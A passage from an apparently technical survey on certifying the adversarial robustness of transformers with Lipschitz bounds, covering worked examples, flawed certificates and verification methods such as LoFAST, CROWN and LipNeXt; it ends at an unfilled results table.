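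With separate constants, the runner-up does not always determine the radius. If $c$ leads one class by 1 and another by 3, and the constants of the two differences are 1 and 6, the quotients are 1 and 0.5, so the class that is further behind could overtake $c$ under a smaller perturbation.

### When the constant holds only near the input

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argue against using a global Lipschitz constant to certify a prediction. An ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them. The transitions determine the global constant, which then applies even to inputs far from any transition.

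Their theorem uses the largest gradient in a ball around the input instead. Let $L_j(R)$ be the greatest length of the gradient of $F_c-F_j$ at any point within distance $R$ of $x$. The prediction cannot change within the radius

$$\alpha=\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{L_j(R)}\right\}.$$

The proof bounds how far the lead of $c$ can fall along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. If $\delta$ is no longer than $R$, the whole line lies in the ball, and the lead falls by at most $L_j(R)\lVert\delta\rVert$. If $\delta$ is longer, part of the line lies outside the ball, where the gradient norm may be larger than $L_j(R)$, so the certified radius can never exceed $R$.

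The certified radius depends on the constant, and the constant depends on the ball to be certified, so we choose $R$ first, bound the gradient on the ball of radius $R$, and take the smaller of $R$ and the quotient. Every choice of $R$ gives a valid certificate, but a poor choice gives a smaller one. As $R$ grows, the constant cannot decrease, so the quotient cannot increase. The best $R$ is therefore the one that equals the quotient, and bisection finds it quickly. The same search works with an upper bound in place of $L_j(R)$, provided the bound holds over the whole ball.

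Hein and Andriushchenko assume that the scores are continuously differentiable. Weng and colleagues prove the guarantee for any Lipschitz classifier, which extends it to ReLU networks. If the inputs must satisfy a constraint, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the maximum need only be taken over the part of the ball that satisfies it. For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko found local bounds up to 8 times smaller than those from global constants.

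### Two tokens, worked through

A small example shows what happens with each number the earlier procedures produce. It has one attention head and two scalar tokens, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$, which must both stay between −2 and 2. All weights are 1, so $A=V=1$.

The first token has two scores of zero, so it attends equally to both tokens and its output is 1. The second has scores 0 and 4, which give weights of 0.018 and 0.982 and an output of 1.964. The Jacobian formula of Castin and colleagues gives

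$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\-0.053&1.123\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}2.253&0.691\\0.691&1.512\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry 1.5 is the sum of the attention weight, 0.5, and the variance of the two tokens, 1. The larger eigenvalue of $J^\top J$ is 2.666, and its square root, 1.633, is the local constant. Power iteration with JVPs alone would return 1.407, the larger eigenvalue of $J$. The largest norm of $J$ on a fine grid over the square of permitted inputs is about 2.08, near $(-0.45,\,2)$.

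*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* gives a bound at one input that depends on the norms of the attention matrix, the token matrix and the softmax Jacobian. Here the attention matrix has norm 1.133 and the token matrix has norm 2. The first token's attention weights are equal, so the softmax Jacobian's norm takes its largest possible value, 0.5. The bound is therefore $1.133+2\cdot2^2\cdot0.5=5.13$.

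For the whole square, the token radius is $R=2$. The regional bound of Castin and colleagues is $\sqrt3\,(16\cdot3+2)^{1/2}=12.25$ with the factor $n+1$ that their proof supports, and $\sqrt3\,(16\cdot9+2)^{1/2}=20.93$ with the factor $4n+1$ stated in their theorem. The sum of the three norms gives $\sqrt2+4(\sqrt2+1)=11.07$.

Suppose a classifier subtracts 0.06 from the first output and chooses between two classes by the sign of this score. At $(0,2)$ the score is 0.94. This is also the margin, because a single score whose sign decides the class is equivalent to a difference between two scores, so no factor of $\sqrt2$ is needed. The score cannot change faster than the layer's output, so any Lipschitz bound for the layer also applies to the score.

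### The false certificate

Dividing the margin by the local constant gives $0.94/1.633=0.576$, but this is not a certified radius, because the prediction changes at the input $(-0.5,\,2)$, at distance 0.5. There, the first token has scores 0.25 and −1, which give weights of 0.777 and 0.223. Its output is $-0.389+0.445=0.057$ after rounding, and subtracting 0.06 leaves −0.003.

The local constant was correct only at the starting point. As $x_1$ falls from 0 to −0.5, the output becomes more sensitive, and over the whole step it falls by an average of 1.89 per unit of distance. The gradient of the first output alone has length 1.58 at the starting point. Using this more precise figure would give a "radius" of 0.59, which is even further from the true radius.

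The nearest change of sign within the square is about 0.498 from $(0,2)$. With the margin divided by each constant in turn, the results are:

| Constant | Value | Radius | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration with JVPs only | 1.41 | 0.67 | False |
| Norm of $J$ at the input | 1.63 | 0.58 | False |
| Largest norm on a grid | 2.08 | 0.45 | True, but not proved |
| Bound at the input | 5.13 | 0.18 | True, but not proved |
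| Sum of the three norms | 11.07 | 0.0849 | Certified |
| Castin and colleagues, from the proof | 12.25 | 0.0767 | Certified |
| Castin and colleagues, as stated | 20.93 | 0.0449 | Certified |

The last three radii are rounded down, because rounding up would give a larger radius than the proof supports. They are also 6 to 11 times smaller than the true distance to a change of class, so a small certified radius is weak evidence that a prediction is fragile.

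The bound at the input is an upper bound, but it applies only at $(0,2)$ and so has the same gap in its proof as the norm of $J$. It happens to be large enough here to make up for the rise in sensitivity nearby. Extending it to a neighbourhood, with the allowance worked out in the previous section, gives a real certificate and shows how the search over $R$ works:

| Chosen $R$ | Bound on the ball | Margin divided by bound | Certified radius |
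|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.44 | 0.172 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 5.75 | 0.163 | 0.10 |
| 0.154 | 6.09 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 0.30 | 7.07 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| 0.50 | 8.51 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

In the first row, the quotient is 0.172, but the bound used to compute it holds only for inputs up to 0.05 away. The best choice of radius is about 0.154, twice the radius that the proof by Castin and colleagues gives for the whole square.

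The two kinds of certificate also cover slightly different inputs. The token at 2 is on the edge of the permitted range, so the regional bounds cover only the half of each disc where $x_2$ is at most 2. Extending the bound from the proof to the full disc requires increasing the token radius from 2 to about 2.072, which reduces the certified radius from 0.0767 to 0.0717. The neighbourhood bound already holds on the full disc.

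### From a grid to a proof

The grid maximum of 2.08 would give a radius of 0.45, much larger than any certified so far, but the norm could be higher between grid points. It isn't in this example, but it would be if the query-key weight were 100 instead of 1. A grid with spacing 0.1 that starts at −1.95 would then give a maximum below 3, although the norm at $(0,2)$ would be over 100. The grid would miss this because the first token would switch its attention within a band around $x_1=0$ that is narrow enough to fit between grid points.

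A proof needs a limit on how much the gradient can change between grid points. For the score in the example, differentiating twice and bounding each term over the square shows that the gradient changes by at most 22 per unit of distance. No point of the square is further than $h/\sqrt2$ from a grid with spacing $h$. The score's constant is therefore at most the largest gradient on the grid plus $22h/\sqrt2$:

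| Spacing | Grid points | Certified constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,681 | 3.64 | 0.258 |
| 0.01 | 160,801 | 2.24 | 0.420 |
| 0.001 | 16,008,001 | 2.10 | 0.448 |

Even the coarsest of these grids gives a better certificate than the general formulas. A strict certificate would also account for the rounding errors in the computed gradients, which are tiny here.

The method works because the input has only two numbers. With 100 tokens of width 768, a grid with just two values per coordinate would have $2^{76{,}800}$ points. Larger networks need a method that bounds the Jacobian over a whole ball without evaluating it at individual inputs.

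*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) computes a certified bound on the norm of a feed-forward network's Jacobian over a ball of inputs. The algorithm first finds a range for each unit's input that holds for every network input in the ball. Each range limits the slope of the unit's activation function. Working backwards through the weight matrices, the algorithm turns these limits into a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the Jacobian. A matrix filled with the largest absolute value each entry can take has a norm at least as large as that of any Jacobian in the ball, so its norm is a certified bound.

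Propagating simple intervals from layer to layer gives very loose bounds. RecurJac tightens them by using the bounds already found for one layer to determine the sign of some terms in the next, which lets it merge those units into the neighbouring weights. Zhang and colleagues report local Lipschitz constants up to two orders of magnitude smaller than those from an earlier method without this step. Their algorithm requires elementwise, non-decreasing activation functions. Attention doesn't meet this requirement because it multiplies tokens by tokens and its softmax couples the scores, so it needs its own rules.

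### False certificates from a real program

The mistake in the two-token example is easy to see, but similar mistakes can go unnoticed in working software. Tobler and colleagues examined a certifier that Leino and co-authors had published with a method for training robust networks. It estimates Lipschitz constants during training and uses them afterwards to certify predictions.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, without trying to make it robust. It classified 98.45% of the test images correctly. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the true Lipschitz constants essentially the same. Because of a bug, the program computed far smaller constants for the rescaled network. At a radius of 1.58, it reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly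 classified and certified. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

They found two more faults. The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though the margin of such an output is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces one. When the weights were very small, rounding made the computed constant exactly zero, so the program again certified predictions that were not robust. They add that the underlying method for estimating the constants would not guarantee an upper bound even without these faults.

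Their own certifier computes guaranteed upper bounds with a slower method and uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. However, the proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds at every step, so the certificate covers it only if the margin also allows for that rounding.

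Running attacks inside the certified radius can expose a false certificate, as the input $(-0.5,\,2)$ did above, but failed attacks do not prove that a certificate is correct.

### What a valid certificate has to state

Anyone who wants to check a certificate, or rely on it, needs the following:

- The function, from the quantity that changes to the final scores. This includes any rescaling of the input, the normalisation layers and the number format.
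- The input, the predicted class and the margin. If the scores come from rounded arithmetic, the margin must be reduced by the largest possible error.
- The set of changes that the certificate covers, with the norm, the units and any constraint such as a range of pixel values.
- The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the set on which it holds, and the proof. The set must contain the straight line from the input to every changed input that the certificate covers.
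- The formula for the radius, including whether the constant belongs to the full score vector, which requires the $\sqrt2$, or to a difference of two scores.

As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog with a large margin, a valid certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius.

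The function in the first item matters just as much. In the two-token example, the score comes straight from the attention layer and the changes apply to the layer's input tokens, so the layer's constant is the only one needed. In a real network, other layers come before and after. Suppose the part of the network before the attention layer has a constant of at most 10. A radius of 0.0767 at the layer's tokens becomes 0.00767 at the network's input, provided the attention bound holds for all the tokens that inputs within that smaller radius can produce. If there are more layers between attention and the score, their constants reduce the radius further.

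### WARP: a certificate for an internal representation

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, offer certificates for transformers that classify text, and their scope is easy to misread. WARP repairs a trained model that gets certain adversarial texts wrong. It changes the weights of the dense layer just before the final classification layer, by solving a series of optimisation problems, until the correct class leads by at least 1 on every text in the repair set. Each repaired text then receives a certified radius of

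$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{\text{margin}}{2L},\qquad L=\lVert\widetilde W\rVert_2\,\lVert W_c\rVert_2,$$

where $\widetilde W$ holds the repaired weights and $W_c$ those of the classification layer. The activation function between them has constant 1.

The proof wrongly assumes that the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The correct limit for a difference of two scores is $\sqrt2\,L$. The radius is still valid because the formula divides the margin by $2L$, which is larger than $\sqrt2\,L$. Dividing by $\sqrt2\,L$ instead would give a valid radius that is 41% larger.

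The radius applies only to changes in $v$, the vector of 768 numbers that enters the repaired layer. All of the model's attention layers come before that point, so none of them contributes to $L$. Hsu and colleagues write in their introduction that the label cannot change under any perturbation within the radius, which a reader could take to mean changes to the text. Their theorem covers only changes to $v$, and the certificate does not limit how far replacing a word can move $v$.

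Extending the guarantee to the word embeddings would require a certified bound for all the earlier blocks. For the repaired BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the median radius is 0.016. Even if every layer in the 12 earlier blocks had a constant of 1, the product rule from the previous section would give a bound of $1.7\times10^7$ for those blocks, and the radius at the embeddings would be about $10^{-9}$.

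Hsu and colleagues tested their radii by trying 1,000 random changes to $v$ at each size and increasing the size until the label changed. This typically happened at 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and at 250 to 400 times for BERT. They conclude that the true robustness is much greater than the certificates guarantee. But random changes are a weak test in 768 dimensions. For a linear classifier with an exact certificate, the best of 1,000 random directions would need a change about 8 or 9 times the certified radius. The weakness of the test may therefore account for a good part of the factor of 25.

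Their measurements on real adversarial texts give a better idea of how much the certificates cover. For DistilBERT on SST-2, they took 1,207 adversarial texts that the repair had not used and measured the distance from each text's $v$ to that of the nearest repaired text. The median distance was 36.9 certified radii, and only five texts were within 20. For BERT, every adversarial text was more than 90 radii away, so the certificates covered none of them.

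## Transformers designed or verified to give useful certificates

Multiplying the worst-case Lipschitz constants of an ordinary transformer's layers gives certified radii far too small to use. Some researchers therefore build or train networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, while others keep standard attention and bound its behaviour near one input at a time.

A small constant helps only if the margin stays large enough. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on that image, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is at most 1, has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24. Researchers usually train such networks with a loss that rewards large margins, because otherwise the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

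### Attention scores based on distance

L2 attention, the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose for the missing global constant, scores pairs of tokens by distance instead of by inner product. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is

$$-\frac{\lVert Qx_i-Qx_j\rVert^2}{\sqrt k}.$$

Queries and keys share the matrix $Q$, so every token is at distance zero from itself. A token whose squared distance divided by $\sqrt k$ is $D$ therefore gets a weight of at most $e^{-D}$. The derivative multiplies this weight by $D$, and $De^{-D}$ never exceeds 0.37. For distant tokens, the weight shrinks faster than the distance can increase the sensitivity.

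The earlier example with the tokens $0$, $t$ and $-t$ shows the effect. With all weights equal to 1, the first token's output changes with that token at these rates:

| $t$ | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

If the query and key matrices differ, a token's query can be far from its own key and the argument fails. Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention then has no global constant in general. They also multiply each head's output by $Q^\top Q/\sqrt k$, which their proof requires. For $n$ tokens the bound is

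$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt k}\left(4\varphi^{-1}(n-1)+1\right)\Big(\sum_h\lVert Q_h\rVert_2^4\lVert V_h\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\lVert W^O\rVert_2,\qquad \varphi(x)=x\,e^{x+1}.$$

The published theorem has $\lVert Q_h\rVert_2^2$ where it should have $\lVert Q_h\rVert_2^4$. For a single token with $k=1$, $Q=3$ and $V=W^O=1$, the layer multiplies its input by 9, so its Lipschitz constant is 9, but the published formula gives 3.

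Since $\varphi^{-1}(n-1)$ grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$, the bound grows at most like $\sqrt n\log n$. The bound is 115 for one head with 100 tokens and weights scaled so that $\lVert Q\rVert_2^2/\sqrt k$ and the other norms are 1. In a similar setting, the smallest general bound for standard attention was 1,110, and it held only for tokens with norm at most 10. Twelve L2 layers with residual connections would still have a combined bound above $10^{24}$. Kim and colleagues used their result to build invertible attention layers for a character-level language model, not to certify predictions.

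### Designs that aim for a constant near 1

*LipsFormer* replaces every transformer component that can have an unbounded Lipschitz constant. As Brau and colleagues describe it, attention scores use a scaled cosine similarity, so they don't grow with the norm of the token vectors. The normalisation centres each token without dividing by its standard deviation, and a weight scales each layer's output before the residual connection adds it. A small weight lowers each layer's constant, which limits the product of the constants over many layers.

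Brau and colleagues consider such designs more useful for stable training than for certification. To their knowledge, as of October 2026, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks. Attempts include *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023), which starts from pre-trained vision transformers, and *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025), which mixes image patches by shifting features between them.

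Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, ask how much a transformer gives up by having a limited constant. Their attention layer moves a token $x$ a short step against a weighted average of the others:

$$g(x)=x-\eta\sum_jP_j\,Bx_j ,$$

where softmax turns the scores $x^\top Bx_j$ into the weights $P_j$. One matrix $B$ does the work of the queries, keys and values. With the other tokens fixed, the Jacobian of $g$ is $I-\eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Bx_j$ under the weights. The eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and the largest $\lVert Bx_j\rVert^2$. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by that largest value, the eigenvalues of $I-\eta C$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in $x$.

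This design requires a very short step. If the vectors $Bx_j$ can be as long as the tokens of a freshly initialised GPT-2, about 27.7, then $\eta$ can be at most 0.0026. A layer then moves a token by at most 0.072, so moving a token by its own length would take at least 384 layers. A smaller $B$ allows longer steps but makes the attention more uniform.

The theorem covers single-output functions that are 1-Lipschitz in one token and $C$-Lipschitz in all the others together, for any $C$. Networks built from these attention layers and similar feed-forward layers can approximate every such function arbitrarily closely, whatever the number of tokens. Limiting the Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from approximating any function that obeys the same limit.

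That result establishes which networks exist, but not how many layers they need or whether gradient descent would find them. The proof also leaves the network's first and last matrices unconstrained, and then considers only networks whose overall constants stay within the limits. Anyone training such a model would need a way to enforce those limits. Furuya and colleagues add that the permitted $\eta$ depends on the range of inputs reaching each layer, which is hard to estimate precisely, and that their proof doesn't extend to networks with several outputs, such as classifiers with more than two classes.

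The constant of 1 is not enough to certify a layer against an attacker who can change the whole input, because it applies only when one token moves and the context stays fixed. The layers' Lipschitz constant with respect to the context is finite, but no explicit value is given. Furuya and colleagues also cite *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission that likewise starts from a gradient flow but builds its layers from proximal maps, each of which solves a small optimisation problem.

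### Limiting the weights during training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) keep a more conventional transformer and limit the norms of its weight matrices throughout training, using small language models. Furuya and colleagues place their work among methods that reweight the residual branches to stop sensitivity from growing with depth.

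The models with low Lipschitz bounds lost accuracy. The model that matched the ordinary baseline's accuracy had a bound near $10^{264}$, so a margin of 10 would give a certified radius below $10^{-263}$. Weight limits alone were therefore far from giving a usable certificate at normal accuracy, although the large bound does not prove that the model is fragile.

### Leaving attention out

The largest networks with useful Lipschitz certificates contain no attention. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters from operations that are all 1-Lipschitz. Each block computes

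$$Z=\sigma\big(MR^\top\mathcal S(R(X+p))+b\big).$$

Here $p$ is a learned position signal and $b$ a bias. The matrices $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. The operation $\mathcal S$ shifts some channels of the image one place left, right, up or down, so that neighbouring positions exchange information. The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Since no operation can enlarge a change in its input, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays at 1 at any depth.

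Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a filter acting on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter is a shift, possibly with a change of sign, which makes the choice of shifts less arbitrary.

Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training normally takes a lot of computation. The method multiplies each matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, which preserves orthogonality, and approximates the exponential by the first few terms of its series. To correct the small errors this leaves, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout training. A 32-block network multiplies by an orthogonal matrix 96 times. If each of these matrices had a norm of 1.001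 instead of 1, the constant could reach 1.10, which would make the claimed radii 10% too large.

On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter network classifies 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.141. A second network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%. Training takes 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, and certifying an image takes one forward pass.

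The gain from size depends on the radius. At radius 1, the best earlier figure in the paper's comparison is 14.2%, from a network with 51 million parameters. At radius 0.141, the earlier convolutional network BRONet reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, although it also trained on artificially generated images. The larger network has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet and beats it by half a percentage point. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling its depth from 32 to 128 blocks raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

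Even a radius of 1 does not cover a change of 1/255 in every colour value of a 224-by-224 image.

Randomised smoothing, which is commonly tested at radius 1, applies to transformers of any size because it treats the model as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the class the model predicts most often. If the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ under the noise, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a radius of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Brau and colleagues show that this is itself a Lipschitz certificate, with a constant that depends only on $\sigma$. However, it covers the smoothed classifier, not the original model, and it holds only with a chosen probability because the method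 estimates $p_A$ by sampling. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same class and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. Using 100,000 copies raises it only to about 1.90.

### Bounding standard attention near one input

*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) analyzes attention without changing its formula. Its method, LoFAST, bounds the distance between $F(X')$ and $F(X)$ for every $X'$ within $\epsilon$ of the input $X$. A certificate needs only these comparisons with $X$, whereas a Lipschitz constant on the same ball would have to hold for every pair of inputs in it.

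For one head, with a token in each row of $X$, the output changes by

$$P'X'V^\top-PXV^\top=P(X'-X)V^\top+(P'-P)X'V^\top .$$

The first part is the change in output that would occur if the attention pattern stayed fixed. It is linear in the input change, so its largest size is $\epsilon$ times a spectral norm. Havens and colleagues combine all heads and the residual connection into one matrix before taking the norm, which lets these terms partly cancel. They compute the norm by power iteration, so a strict certificate would need a certified bound on it.

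The second part of the bound contains the change in the pattern. The scores change by at most $\epsilon$ times another spectral norm plus a term in $\epsilon^2$, and softmax multiplies that change by at most a constant. LoFAST uses 1 for this constant, but the correct value is $\tfrac12$, so the second part of the bound could be half as large.

The two-token example from the previous section shows what the method can gain. For the tokens 0 and 2 and a margin of 0.94, the output changes by at most

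$$1.133\,\epsilon+c\,\epsilon\,(4+\epsilon)(2+\epsilon),$$

where $c$ is the softmax constant. With $c=1$ the certified radius is 0.096, and with $c=\tfrac12$ it is 0.166. The neighbourhood bound gave 0.154 and the bound for the whole square 0.0767, while the nearest actual change of class was 0.498 away.

On a single attention layer with its residual connection, the method is very accurate. At $\epsilon=0.1$, Havens and colleagues used gradient ascent to find an input that changed the output by 0.286, and their bound was 0.294. The *SpecFormer* bound, which covers pairs of inputs in a ball, was 197.

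In a deeper network, the bound on one layer's output change becomes the $\epsilon$ of the next attention layer, and all other layers must be 1-Lipschitz. Havens and colleagues say their certificates depend heavily on controlling the norms of the weights. So although LoFAST keeps the standard attention formula, it does not certify an arbitrary pre-trained transformer.

### Carrying bounds through the network

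Verifiers in the CROWN family bound each intermediate quantity above and below by linear functions of the input, one operation at a time, until they reach the margin. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, no input in the region changes the prediction. Linear layers are easy to bound this way, but attention is harder because it multiplies queries by keys and then applies softmax, and both operations are nonlinear.

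Shi and co-authors worked out linear limits for the products in 2020. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain and improve them. Suppose $q$ lies between $q^L$ and $q^U$, and $k$ between $k^L$ and $k^U$. Then $(q-q^L)(k^U-k)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

$$qk\le k^Uq+q^Lk-q^Lk^U .$$

Shi and co-authors always use this plane. Expanding $(q^U-q)(k-k^L)\ge0$ gives a second one, $qk\le k^Lq+q^Uk-q^Uk^L$. If $q$ and $k$ both range from $-1$ to 1, the first plane is $q-k+1$ and the second is $k-q+1$. At $q=1$ and $k=-1$, the product is $-1$, the first plane gives 3, and the second is exact. At $q=-1$ and $k=1$, the first plane is exact and the second gives 3.

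The smaller of the two planes is always the better bound, but the minimum is not linear. Choosing between planes for every product would create too many cases to handle, since one head of width 64 with 100 tokens computes 640,000 products for its scores. Liu and colleagues use the identity $\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, which lets them apply existing linear bounds for ReLU units. A fast version of their method picks a plane by a rule, and a slower one adjusts the planes by gradient descent until the certificate succeeds or the search ends. They tested the method on ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, with 140 tasks each. It improved precision on most of the tasks, though it took more time.

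DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses zonotopes instead of pairs of planes. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of shared variations, so it can represent quantities that vary together.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves one step of verifying softmax exactly. After bounding each score separately, a verifier must find the smallest possible value of $\sum_jc_jP_j$, where $P_j$ are the softmax weights and the coefficients $c_j$ describe how they affect the margin. Raising one score while the others stay fixed either always increases this sum or always decreases it, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. The tokens with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest. Sorting the tokens by coefficient therefore leaves only $K+1$ combinations to check for $K$ tokens, instead of $2^K$.

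Suppose three tokens have coefficients $-1$, 0 and 1 and scores between 0 and 1. The attention-weighted sum of the coefficients is $-0.36$ if only the first score is raised to 1, $-0.27$ if the first two are raised, and 0 if all or none are, so the exact minimum is $-0.36$. Bounding each attention weight separately gives $-0.42$, because it combines the largest first weight with the smallest third weight, which require different values of the second score. A bound that uses only the score ranges cannot be tighter than the exact minimum. A tighter bound has to use how the scores vary with each other or with the values.

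### What these verifiers can certify

In the largest standard-attention comparison among these studies, Havens and colleagues ran LoFAST and α,β-CROWN, a verifier that also tunes its linear limits for each input, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The vision transformers had tokens of width 128. The table gives the percentage of images certified at three Euclidean radii:

| Model and method | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Seconds per image |
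|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, α,β-CROWN | 41.2 | 14.1 | failed | 6.7 |
| 3 layers, LoFAST | 29.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 0.055 |
| 5 layers, α,β-CROWN | 44.7 | failed | failed | 20.4 |
| 5 layers, LoFAST | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.094 |

The failures came from numbers too large for the program to handle. At six layers, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. Each method certified some images that the other could not. Running LoFAST first and then α,β-CROWN on the remaining images certified 20.0% of images at radius 0.05 on the three-layer model, and took less time than α,β-CROWN alone.

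LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.141, seven times the smallest radius in the table. It has 256 million parameters and its designers chose every part for certification, so the difference cannot be attributed to attention alone. But the difference supports Brau and colleagues' assessment that transformers are still well behind.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi report results in the maximum norm, on even smaller models. For a classifier that only distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, using 16 image patches, their method certified 77.8% of predictions at a radius of 0.03, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits, their method certified 1.2% and CROWN 0.1%. These shares count only correctly classified images. For a complete block with attention, a residual connection and a feed-forward part, they combined the new bound with CROWN and certified 14.0% of Fashion-MNIST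 clothing images at a radius of 0.02, up from 5.6%.

In selected small experiments, their bound took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for a version of CROWN with tuned slopes and 268 to 395 seconds for a verifier that splits the inputs into cases. The exact softmax step takes very little of the time in a complete block, so most of the remaining work is in bounding the scores, the values and the later layers.

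### Single heads of GPT-2

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds each attention head of a trained language model separately. The certificate limits how far changes to the normalised tokens that a head reads can move its output in a chosen direction, such as the direction that favours one next word over another.

Ataei proves that the main obstacle to finding attention's exact worst case is the product of query and key, not softmax. If the query is fixed and only the keys and values vary in balls or boxes, an algorithm can find the exact worst case quickly, in a median of 0.13 seconds per GPT-2 head and setting. If the query varies too, and each token can move within a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens.

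The certificate for the harder case introduces new variables for all the products and constrains them together. The amount by which it overestimates the true worst case shrinks with the square of the permitted change, while the resulting shift in the output shrinks only in proportion. Halving the permitted change therefore roughly halves the relative error. On every head of GPT-2 small, the certificate was tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

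CROWN loses accuracy because it bounds each operation separately. For example, if $\delta$ is a vector of length at most 1 with 768 entries, the sum of its squared entries is at most 1. But each entry can reach 1 on its own, so bounding the squares separately gives a total of 768. The variance in layer normalisation has this structure, and Ataei calculates an excess factor of 767 for the second-order part in GPT-2 small. Tuning the slopes of the linear bounds cannot remove this excess.

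Solvers for such problems return approximate answers, which can fall below the true maximum, as the results of unfinished power iteration can. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run, an actual input produced a value above the solver's reported maximum. Ataei therefore computes a corrected bound that remains valid for any approximate solution and allows for rounding.

The main limit is computing time. On four processor threads, one head with a varying query took a median of 22 seconds with 5 tokens, 115 seconds with 9 and 382 seconds with 13. Covering all 144 heads at 13 tokens would take about 15 hours for one text and one direction per head.

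Even then, the bounds would not certify the model's next word. Each bound allows the head's inputs to vary within a given region, but does not establish which changes to the text keep them there. To follow a change through several blocks, a proof must also bound the error in each block's linear approximation. Bound propagation is the natural tool for this, though in Ataei's tests on GPT-2 blocks its excess was slightly larger than the theory for separate operations predicts.

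## What the estimates say about attacks on real models

Most transformers have certified radii too small to matter, but Lipschitz estimates could still be useful if models with lower estimates were harder to attack. Hu et al. and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* provide evidence on this from attacks on vision transformers trained with a penalty designed to lower the Lipschitz constant of attention.

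### A penalty on the weight norms

SpecFormer, the method of Hu and colleagues, adds this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\left(\lVert Q\rVert_2^2+\lVert K\rVert_2^2+\lVert V\rVert_2^2\right).$$

It estimates each norm with a single warm-started step of power iteration per update. The penalty makes ordinary training take about 1.5 times as long.

The main attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the model's loss while keeping every colour value within a fixed distance of the original. FGSM takes only one step. AutoAttack combines several attacks and needs no tuning by hand. Hu and colleagues used two PGD steps and a maximum change of 2/255 for ordinarily trained models. For models trained on attacked images (adversarial training), they used 20 steps and a maximum change of 8/255.

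The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B in percent, without and with the penalty:

| Training and dataset | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
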